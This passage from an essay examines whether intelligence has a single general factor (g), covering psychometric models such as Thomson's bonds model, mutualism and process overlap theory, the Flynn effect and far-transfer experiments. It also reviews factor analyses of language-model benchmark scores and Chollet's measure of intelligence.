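Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". With the words in brackets, he left open the possibility that *g* was several things. Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, and Spearman had devised a correction for it. Among 24 village children, ratings of intelligence correlated 0.38 on average with tests of hearing, sight and judging weights. His correction raised this to 1.01, although no correlation can exceed 1. He took this as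 evidence that whatever the ratings had in common was identical to whatever the sense tests had in common, but 24 children were too few to support so exact a conclusion.

### The same factor from different tests

A single factor rarely accounts for everything that tests share. Spearman noticed that two Latin papers had something in common that two French papers lacked, and later psychologists found many such clusters of related tests. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow abilities such as spelling at the bottom, broad ones such as Cattell's two in the middle, and *g* at the top.

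Cattell and his student John Horn did not accept the top level. They thought that *g* was a mixture whose contents would change with the choice of tests. Carroll agreed that a general factor depends partly on the tests that go into it.

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether different test batteries produce the same general factor. They studied 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart, along with some of their spouses and relatives. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which different psychologists had designed with different ideas of what intelligence includes. The tests ranged from defining words to tracing a path through a grid of dots. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a successful replication with five batteries,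 and Johnson and Bouchard (2005) used the original result to argue against Cattell and Horn.

This is strong evidence that *g* is not an accident of which tests are chosen. But *g* could be a stable summary of test scores without being their cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two examples. Factor analysis of readings from several poor thermometers in many places will recover the temperature, which caused the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that rise and fall together, but it does not cause them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical pattern, which almost nobody disputes, psychometric *g*, and the supposed capacity behind it psychological *g*.

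Proposed causes of the general factor include mental energy (Spearman's own suggestion), the speed of nerve cells, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) and brain size. After a century of research, none of them has general support as the single cause.

### Thomson's model of many small causes

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could appear without any single cause. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small elements, such as pieces of knowledge, habits and inherited features of the brain. People differ in which elements work, and having one that works makes a person no more likely to have another. Each test uses a random selection of the elements, and the score is how many of them work.

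If one test uses 300 elements and another uses 500, they will share about 150. Their correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 300 × 500, which gives 150/387 = 0.39. More generally, if the tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of N elements, the expected overlap is p₁p₂N, and

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

This table applies the formula to four tests.

| | Test 1 (p = 0.3) | Test 2 (p = 0.5) | Test 3 (p = 0.6) | Test 4 (p = 0.8) |
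|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.39 | | | |
| Test 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | | |
| Test 4 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.69 | |
| Loading | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Each loading is the square root of p, and each correlation is exactly the product of two loadings. A psychologist who knew only the correlations would find a perfect general factor, even though 1,000 independent causes produced them. With actual random selections, the results would differ slightly from these values, but the differences shrink as the number of elements grows.

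Thomson's model also predicts Johnson and colleagues' result. The formula is the same whether two tests come from one battery or two, so general factors from different batteries should correlate almost perfectly. The result therefore counts against Horn's idea of a changing mixture but not against Thomson's model. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the model. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, states that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of the brain.

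Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman in *A Gaggle of g's*. He argues that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, because elements that help with every kind of test are already pieces of it. He also regards p as the loading under another name. Tredoux is right that the model needs elements with many uses, since tests that shared no elements would not correlate. But a large collection of such elements is not a single capacity. Similarly, a household's wealth is a real total, and richer households tend to have more of most things, but a household can increase that total only by adding particular things to it.

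His other, more serious objection is that hard problems often have to be solved in steps, each of which depends on the one before, so a mind needs something to coordinate its elements, not just more elements. Thomson never explained how this coordination would work, but he was offering a model of scores and did not commit himself to any account of what the elements were.

Two other psychologists, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, raised objections to Thomson's model based on evidence. The model gives high loadings to tests that use much of the mind, but they said that some very narrow tests also have high loadings. They also said that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two that look alike, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Finally, brain damage sometimes removes one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to widely shared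 elements should lower every score. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are reliable. The finding about brain damage is also hard to explain with a single cause, unless the damage affects only the specific part of an ability.

### Abilities that help each other grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed a third explanation, which they call mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. If ecologists measured the water quality, plants and fish of many lakes, they might find that lakes with good scores on one measure had good scores on the others. They would not need to suppose that lakes have a general factor inside them, because clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. Mental abilities may help each other in the same way as a child grows up. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn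 good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory.

Their model adapts an equation that biologists use for populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is the level of one ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. It depends on genes and environment.
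- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and Σ adds up the help from all the other abilities.

Each ability xᵢ stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is its own limit Kᵢ plus a contribution from every other ability. Suppose there are 16 abilities, and each gains 5% of the level of each of the others. Suppose the limits all vary by the same amount between people and are unrelated, so that someone with a high limit for memory is no more likely to have a high limit for vocabulary. Any two adult abilities will then correlate at 0.51, and a single dimension will account for 54% of the variance. Weak effects among many abilities are therefore enough to produce a general factor about as large as the one psychologists find.

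In this model, *g* is like the economic index. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) that if the model is accurate, looking for *g* in the genes or the brain is pointless.

Mutualism also implies that people who are strong in one ability should later improve faster in others, which a single fixed cause does not imply. In a 2017 study, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. This fits mutualism well, but the researchers only observed these changes, so something else, such as a good school, might have caused both the higher starting scores and the larger gains.

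The model also implies that correlations between abilities should be weak in young children and strengthen with age. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is already stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that his argument rests on a mistaken premise. A model that allows almost any pattern of help between abilities can fit a lot of data, so direct evidence that one ability improves another supports it better than a good fit does.

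### Bottlenecks in attention and working memory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes, but they don't think the processes are interchangeable. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes two kinds of process. Most tests require executive processes, such as controlling attention and updating working memory, and strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another. Other processes belong to one domain, such as language, and can make up for each other within it.

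For example, suppose a verbal puzzle requires someone to keep several facts in mind and to understand some difficult words. A person manages the first 50% of the time and the second 90%, so she solves 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of such puzzles. A perfect vocabulary would raise this only to 50%. Her working memory would limit her in the same way on number and shape puzzles, so her scores on all three kinds would be similar.

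If this is right, tests that rely heavily on working memory should have high loadings on the general factor, and correlations between tests should be stronger among people with weak executive processes, because the same weakness limits their scores on every test. A single cause that simply adds to every score would not produce the second pattern. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found much stronger correlations among people with low scores than among people with high ones. Later studies have generally found a smaller difference, and van der Maas and colleagues say that mutualism can also explain the difference.

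Direct evidence for the executive processes is weaker. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes* compared people's reasoning with their performance on tasks that require them to ignore distractions, switch between rules or clear working memory. The correlations were small and inconsistent, and general speed predicted reasoning better. This may be partly because performance on these tasks is hard to measure reliably.

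### Other species and the size of the brain

A general factor in animals would at least show that *g* does not depend on schools or language. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice several unrelated learning tasks, such as navigating a maze and avoiding a shock. One factor accounted for 38% of the variance in their performance. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this and many other studies in 2017 and concluded that general intelligence probably exists in several species, including some rodents and primates.

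Later evidence was weaker. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185. If every pair of ten tasks correlated at that level, the first dimension would account for about 27% of the variance. Animals are hard to test, because hunger or boldness may raise a mouse's scores on every task and so strengthen the correlations for reasons unrelated to learning, while measurement error weakens them. Even a strong factor in mice would not establish its cause, since overlapping processes could produce it in mice too.

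Burkart and colleagues also distinguish differences within a species from differences between species. Primate species that use more tools tend to learn more from each other and find more new ways to get food. Comparing species is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind when he puts a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein on one scale. But whatever causes the differences between species doesn't necessarily explain why people differ from each other.

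Of the candidates for a single cause, brain size is the easiest to measure. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Tredoux cites a figure of about 0.4 for adults, and studies that use longer and better tests tend to find higher values. Volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in intelligence at a correlation of 0.24 and 16% at 0.4, so most of the differences between people must have other causes. Thomson could also say that a larger brain has room for more elements, and a supporter of mutualism could say that it raises the limits of many abilities.

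### Rising scores and schooling

Changes in scores are more informative, because a single cause should change the score on each test in proportion to that test's loading on *g*. If *g* rises by one standard deviation, scores on a test with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.8 standard deviations, and scores on a test with a loading of 0.4 should rise by 0.4.

Test scores rose through most of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. In 2015 Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries. They found that overall scores had risen by 2.8 points per decade, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Scores had risen by 4.1 points per decade on fluid tests and 2.1 on crystallised tests.

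A rise in *g* should raise scores most on the tests with the highest loadings. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's Matrices, a fluid test in which people complete patterns of shapes, had 0.67. Vocabulary scores should therefore have risen more than scores on pattern tests, but they rose less. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier combined many comparisons of this kind in 2013 and found a correlation of −0.38 between a test's loading and its gain. So scores on most tests can rise together for decades without a single underlying quantity rising. Better schooling, better nutrition and greater familiarity with tests may each have raised a different set of scores.

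The Flynn effect does not refute the theory that a single cause explains differences in test scores within a generation. As with height, those differences may have a different cause from the rise between generations.

Schooling is one of the few influences on test scores that researchers can study almost as an experiment. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from 28 studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised scores by an average of 3.4 IQ points. The gain was about 1 point in studies that compared people who had scored alike as children but stayed in school for different lengths of time, 2 points in studies that used changes in the school leaving age, and 5 points in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. All three methods found gains and they have different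 weaknesses, so the conclusion that school raises scores is fairly secure.

It is less clear that school raises *g*. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. People with more education did better in old age than their childhood scores predicted. In the best-fitting model, education improved scores on particular tests directly rather than by raising *g*. The study covered only one group of people born in a single year, so it needs repeating elsewhere. But its result is consistent with the Flynn effect, and with the finding that memory exercises generally don't improve performance on unlike tasks.

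### What would settle the causal question

The rival models can predict the same correlations, so more test scores are unlikely to settle which model is right. Researchers would have to change one thing and measure many abilities for years afterwards. If improving a single property of the brain, such as the speed of its signals, raised every test score in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor, it would be strong evidence for a single cause. If improving children's vocabulary made their reasoning grow faster in later years, it would support mutualism. Under process overlap theory, improving working memory should raise scores most on tests where it had limited performance, and hardly at all on others.

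Effects like these could easily be too small for an ordinary trial to detect. In the example with 16 abilities, raising one ability by six points would eventually raise each of the others by one. A trial lasting a few weeks might miss this.

Genes offer a natural version of the same test. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues estimated that one factor accounts for 58% of the genetic variance in seven cognitive tests. But thousands of genes with overlapping effects could produce such a factor, just as Thomson's elements do, so the result doesn't settle whether the factor is a single capacity. Stronger evidence would come from finding out whether most of the genes involved affect all the tests in proportion to their loadings, or whether each gene affects a different few tests.

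### Why *g* is not a quantity to turn up

Even if psychologists found a single cause of *g*, an engineer might not be able to build a more intelligent machine by increasing it. If ten identical pocket calculators had different amounts of battery charge, and those with less charge did every kind of calculation more slowly, their scores on timed tests of addition, division and square roots would show a strong general factor with a single cause. But charging all the batteries would only bring the calculators up to their normal speed, and wouldn't enable them to do other tasks, such as playing chess.

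If ten identical copies of a program could each do everything an educated adult can, their scores would not differ, so there would be no correlations and no general factor, even though every copy would be broadly capable. The lack of a single human capacity would therefore not prevent engineers from building broadly capable machines. If Thomson was right, they could add useful parts, and if mutualism is right, they could build parts that improve each other. Both theories fit the idea of the brain as a system of systems, so the positive manifold does not refute Goldfeder and colleagues.

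The general factor, *g*, gives little support to Bostrom and Yudkowsky either. Their argument requires a capacity that can grow far beyond the human range, and *g* describes only how people within that range differ from one another. They have to rely on other evidence, such as what machines can already do and how machines' abilities change as engineers make them larger.

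## Do AI systems show a general factor?

In studies that treat benchmarks as tests and AI models as test-takers, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the correlations are usually stronger than those between people's scores on different tests. But AI companies build each new model to beat earlier ones, and this alone could produce positive correlations across benchmarks. In the invented example below, four models come out each year. Each cell gives a model's score on a law benchmark, then its score on a coding benchmark.

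| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| 2025 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 2026 | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Across all 12 models, the two scores correlate at 0.91 because both rise by 20 points a year. Within any one year they are unrelated, so subtracting each year's average reduces the correlation to zero.

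### Open models and the effect of size

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for a general factor in scores from a public leaderboard. The final version, from 2024, started with 3,862 models but kept only 591, because many were slight variants of each other. The 12 tests covered subjects such as mathematics, history, health and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

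Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor above four broad abilities, as in Carroll's hierarchy, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor fitted the scores badly. They settled on a model with a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between similar tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Because they chose this model after seeing the data, the 66% figure is less trustworthy than the correlations.

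Some of the difference between AI systems and people comes from the tests. Several had more than 1,000 questions, and long tests contain less measurement error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests also overlapped a good deal, and three sets of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the tests covered spatial ability, memory or speed.

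These models answered only 49% of the questions correctly on average, so a general factor in AI scores does not show that machines have reached the human level. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. The correlation was 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers a network learns in training. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

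Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. He studied 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm or working out what shape a piece of code draws. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the main results. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared across the benchmarks. When Kearns removed the part of each model's scores that its size predicted, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

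Even after this correction, scores on the puzzles correlated about as strongly as human test scores do. The correction may also remove too much. If larger networks are better at everything because they are larger, size is a cause of general ability, and subtracting its effect subtracts some of that ability. Kearns's own statistical model allows for this, since in it size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores.

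### Whether the factor is weakening

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found a stronger pattern in a smaller sample. Only 19 of his 39 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor, accounted for 90% of the variance. When he removed the steady rise in scores over time, it still accounted for 77%.

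Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor rose while every company was training larger versions of similar models, and fell when some began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it. He calculates that with seven models, randomly shuffled scores produce a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four.

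Another, simpler possible explanation for the earlier fall from 92% to 80% is that models released within a few months of each other by leading companies may all score close to the maximum on an old benchmark. The remaining differences are small and partly due to luck, which weakens correlations even if the same cause still affects the scores.

Krakauer also argues that once the general component is removed, progress on one benchmark comes at the expense of another. He found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, his five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the component, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another, and with five benchmarks this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative figures are therefore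 not evidence of a trade-off. The exceptions are more informative because they may reflect smaller factors beneath the general one. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and coding at 0.53.

### Zhu's study of recent models

Zhu used newer models and wrote down his predictions before analysing the data. His scores come from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The company tests every model itself in the same way, whereas Krakauer had to combine scores from many reports. Zhu's sample has 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. His main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

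Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In one, judges compare pairs of answers to professional tasks, and in another, the model carries out a bank's procedures for a simulated customer. The other eight test skills such as answering science questions, solving physics research problems and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the work benchmarks measure anything that the others don't.

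Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. That share depends heavily on the method. It rose to 90% when he kept only one configuration of each model, and to 94.5% when he used the models' ranks instead of their scores.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. He had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points, so he reports the 14.9-point fall as a failed prediction. The 0.1-point miss is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, which has a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When the analysis used one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points.

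Zhu had also predicted that the work benchmarks would form their own factor. This prediction failed too, because there was only one factor by the rule he had chosen in advance. He extracted three factors anyway, and they have a recognisable pattern. The table shows how strongly six of the benchmarks depend on each factor after the correction for date.

| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
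|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Banking procedures | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Physics research problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Very hard academic questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Zhu describes the factors as practical work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning. Hard reasoning correlates at about 0.7 with each of the other two, so the three look more like parts of one broad ability than separate talents.

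### Predicting scores that the analysis has not seen

Zhu also tested whether several factors are useful for prediction. He hid one work benchmark and tried to predict each model's score on it from its scores on the other 11. He divided the 96 configurations into five groups and made predictions for each group using factors calculated from the other four.

A model's plain average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and Zhu found a similar one for the eight benchmarks that don't imitate work. The first factor alone explained only 11%. Zhu notes that his data only weakly determine that factor's direction, which is another reason for caution about the 74.5%.

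These results come from linear learners, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. Zhu also tried tree learners, which group models by whether their scores pass certain thresholds and predict from each group's average. With tree learners, the plain average beat the three factors on all four work benchmarks. Trees usually need a lot of data, and here they predicted worse than the linear learners whether they used the average or the factors. The linear result is therefore more credible, but it would be more convincing if both kinds of learner had produced it.

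The test of the three factors may also have been easy, because Zhu's set contains two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. When he hid one version, the other was still among the 11, and a factor that gives that version a lot of weight would predict scores on the hidden one. Hiding all the work benchmarks at once, along with any closely related benchmarks, would be a stricter test.

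### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Other researchers have found more than one factor. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and called them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. In 2025 Greg Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, described a second component besides the general one and nicknamed it "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at long tasks with tools but comparatively weak at mathematics and at tasks with images.

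Much of this disagreement comes from the rules for deciding which factors to keep. Most of these rules use eigenvalues. A factor's eigenvalue is the variance it accounts for, with each benchmark contributing one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks add up to 12. In Zhu's data, the largest is 9.53 and the next is 0.91.

Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. To be kept, a dimension must explain more than 20% of the total variance when there are five benchmarks, about 8% when there are 12, and only about 2% when there are 44. Maimon and colleagues used this rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained, so the many factors they found among 44 benchmarks are not surprising.

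Zhu chose parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with random numbers in tables of the same size. It keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in 95% of the random tables. For Zhu's second dimension, that threshold was 1.57. But the first dimension's eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other 11 dimensions together. The second dimension therefore needed 64% of the remainder to pass. It failed with 37%, even though that is a large share for one of 11 dimensions.

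The rule is even less informative for Krakauer's five benchmarks. His first component has an eigenvalue of 4.50, which leaves 0.50 for all the others combined, so no second component could have reached the threshold of 1.48.

A third kind of rule weighs how much each extra factor improves the fit against a penalty for adding it. The Bayesian information criterion, a rule of this kind, gives four factors for Zhu's data. The same 96 configurations can therefore have one factor or four, depending on the rule. Neither count rules out a general factor, because the smaller factors usually correlate with each other, as broad abilities do in people. The number of factors matters less than how much each one improves predictions about new benchmarks.

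### What could produce the correlations

Companies improve their models at many things at once, so part of the pattern comes from time, as in the invented example. Time is unlikely to explain all of it, because a strong first dimension remained after Krakauer and Zhu corrected for date. But companies also differ in wealth. In any given month, a rich company can buy more computing power and better data, hire specialists in both law and coding, and prepare its models for every well-known benchmark. Its models might then lead in everything even if each skill were separate, and correcting for date would not remove this effect.

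Models are also related, since developers often adapt existing ones. Counting near-copies as independent makes results look more certain than they are, but it does not seem to create the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and Zhu found a stronger first factor after removing duplicate configurations.

Krakauer suggests that shared training data might produce the correlations, because most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Text common to every model cannot explain why some models do better than others, but differences in the amount or quality of their text could. A model trained on more of the internet has more law, medicine and code in its training data, and may do better at all three for separate reasons. This explanation would be a version of Thomson's model, with pieces of knowledge as the elements.

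The choice of benchmarks also matters, because most consist of written questions with definite answers. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles like Raven's Matrices in both pictures and text. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although scores on Raven's Matrices correlate strongly with the general factor in humans. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the AI factor covers a narrower range of abilities than the human one.

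The same study has other evidence that the two factors differ. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles but only about 44% of the text ones, whereas models generally did better with text. When searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked. The models received a full record of their moves, but several still searched badly when the boxes appeared as pictures. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions of the tasks that people also found harder. The human group had at most 11 people, so this comparison also needs repeating.

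The results depend just as much on which systems are tested. Every study here compares language models, which companies design to do many things. If researchers added chess engines and AlphaFold, which excel at one task but cannot do the others, the correlations would weaken and some could become negative. The results therefore apply to language models and do not show that every capable machine must have a general factor.

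The remaining possibility is a shared mechanism, such as a way of reasoning that a network learns once and uses for many tasks. This would produce the observed correlations, but so would a combination of the other causes. We cannot tell these explanations apart from leaderboard scores, because newer models usually differ from older ones in size, data, design and training all at once.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

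A company or university could train a set of models itself and vary each ingredient separately. For example, it could use two sizes of network and four kinds of specialised text: code, mathematics, law and medicine. For each kind, a model would get either the normal amount or twice as much, with less miscellaneous text to keep the total the same. Covering every combination would take 2⁵ = 32 models. The team would then score them all on benchmarks that nobody had consulted during training.

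If training on extra code improved only coding scores, extra legal text only legal scores, and so on, models of the same size would show little or no correlation between subjects. The correlations on leaderboards would then probably come from companies adding all kinds of training data together. If extra code improved scores on every benchmark in proportion to that benchmark's loading on the general factor, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism.

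The effect of size would be harder to interpret. Ilić and Gignac describe a 2023 experiment similar to this part of the design, in which Google tested versions of its PaLM 2 model with 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not linearly on every test. This is better evidence that size causes improvement than a correlation across unrelated models. But a larger network might perform better because it has one better mechanism or because it has room for more separate skills. Small models might also work differently from the largest ones, which are too expensive to train 32 times.

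### Achievement or intelligence

In 2024 Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued that language models may have only "artificial achievement", meaning what they have already learned, because a test of intelligence has to be new to whoever takes it. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac reached the same conclusion about their general factor, but they called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

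Correlations between test scores cannot show whether a general factor reflects reasoning ability or acquired knowledge. Spearman's best-known table has a strong general factor, but it consists largely of school examination results, which measure achievement. People who reason well tend to learn more at school, so reasoning and knowledge usually go together in people. They might not in a model, because a company can add knowledge directly by adding training text.

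The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a more direct test in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set of IQ tests for the machine. In the easier version, programmers could supply data and methods after seeing what the tests required. In the harder version, they could add nothing, and the machine would have to organise the information itself. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may partly meet the harder standard, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But an unpublished question can still closely resemble thousands in a model's training data, so the experts would need to invent new kinds of problem as well as new questions.

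## Does ability learned on one task carry over to others?

Experiments can show whether getting better at one task makes a person or a machine better at another, which correlations between scores cannot. Researchers train some learners on one task and then test everyone on different ones. Psychologists have done this with thousands of people, and AI researchers have recently done it with language models.

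### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, or 7 to 8 points on the IQ scale. Chess might make people more intelligent, or intelligent people might be more likely to take it up. To investigate, Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined experiments in which researchers gave children chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory exercises, then tested them on other skills, such as mathematics, reading and reasoning. On average, the chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups, the music groups 0.16 and the memory groups 0.12.

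These figures are misleading because many of the comparison groups were given no new activity. Children may try harder on tests just because they are in an exciting new programme or because adults expect them to improve. More careful studies gave the comparison group a different new activity. The table shows how much this changed the results, again in standard deviations.

| Training | Lead over children who did nothing extra | Lead over children who did another activity |
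|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Neither figure in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Only one of the chess studies had a comparison group of this kind, and its effect was 0.10. The children who practised memory tasks beat the active comparison groups by 0.44 standard deviations on other memory tasks. This near transfer did not extend to reasoning or schoolwork.

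Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, added video games, exercise games and older adults, bringing the total to 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. When they counted only studies with active comparison groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the average far transfer was 0.00, and the average for every kind of training was between −0.03 and 0.02. The figure for chess, 0.01, still came from only three samples. Results varied between studies about as much as expected by chance, so there was no sign that one kind of training worked where the others failed.

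They conclude that far transfer does not exist. The evidence supports this well for the kinds of training they studied, but schooling lasts much longer, and an extra year of it raises IQ scores. Schools also teach many subjects at once, some of them close to the material on the tests, so the gain from schooling may be a collection of near transfers.

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth suggested a reason for these results. They thought that learning one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. Chess experts know tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces by sight, and almost none of that knowledge helps with algebra.

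### Why people can still learn almost anything

People can learn many subjects because they can apply their ability to learn to each one. That ability does not have to grow with use, just as a camera can photograph almost anything without getting better with each picture. A child can learn chess, the violin and geometry by practising each of them, even if none of the three helps with the others.

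The experiments are evidence against the idea that any hard mental exercise strengthens the whole mind, as exercise strengthens a muscle. If people have a single general capacity, a few months of lessons don't noticeably increase it. But the experiments are weak evidence about whether engineers could increase such a capacity in a machine, because engineers can change the machine's size and design, which a music teacher can't do to a pupil's brain.

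### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skills. Developers can produce a high level of skill in an unintelligent system if they build in enough knowledge or give it enough practice. Chollet's measure therefore takes account of three things:

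- Priors are what the system knows, or has built into it, before it starts to learn the task.
- Experience is the information about the task that it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised.

Leaving out some weights, a system that reaches a given level of skill on a task earns

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

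and its intelligence is the average of this over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose systems A and B both learn to read an unfamiliar alphabet with 90% accuracy, A from 10 examples and B from 10 million. If they started with equally little knowledge, A is far more intelligent by this measure. But if A's designers had built in knowledge that would take 20 million examples to acquire, and B's had built in none, then B is more intelligent, because A had twice as much help to reach the same score.

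In practice nobody can count priors in examples, because Chollet defines priors using the lengths of shortest programs. No program can work out these lengths in every case, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's K. Chollet therefore recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that require only basic knowledge they share.

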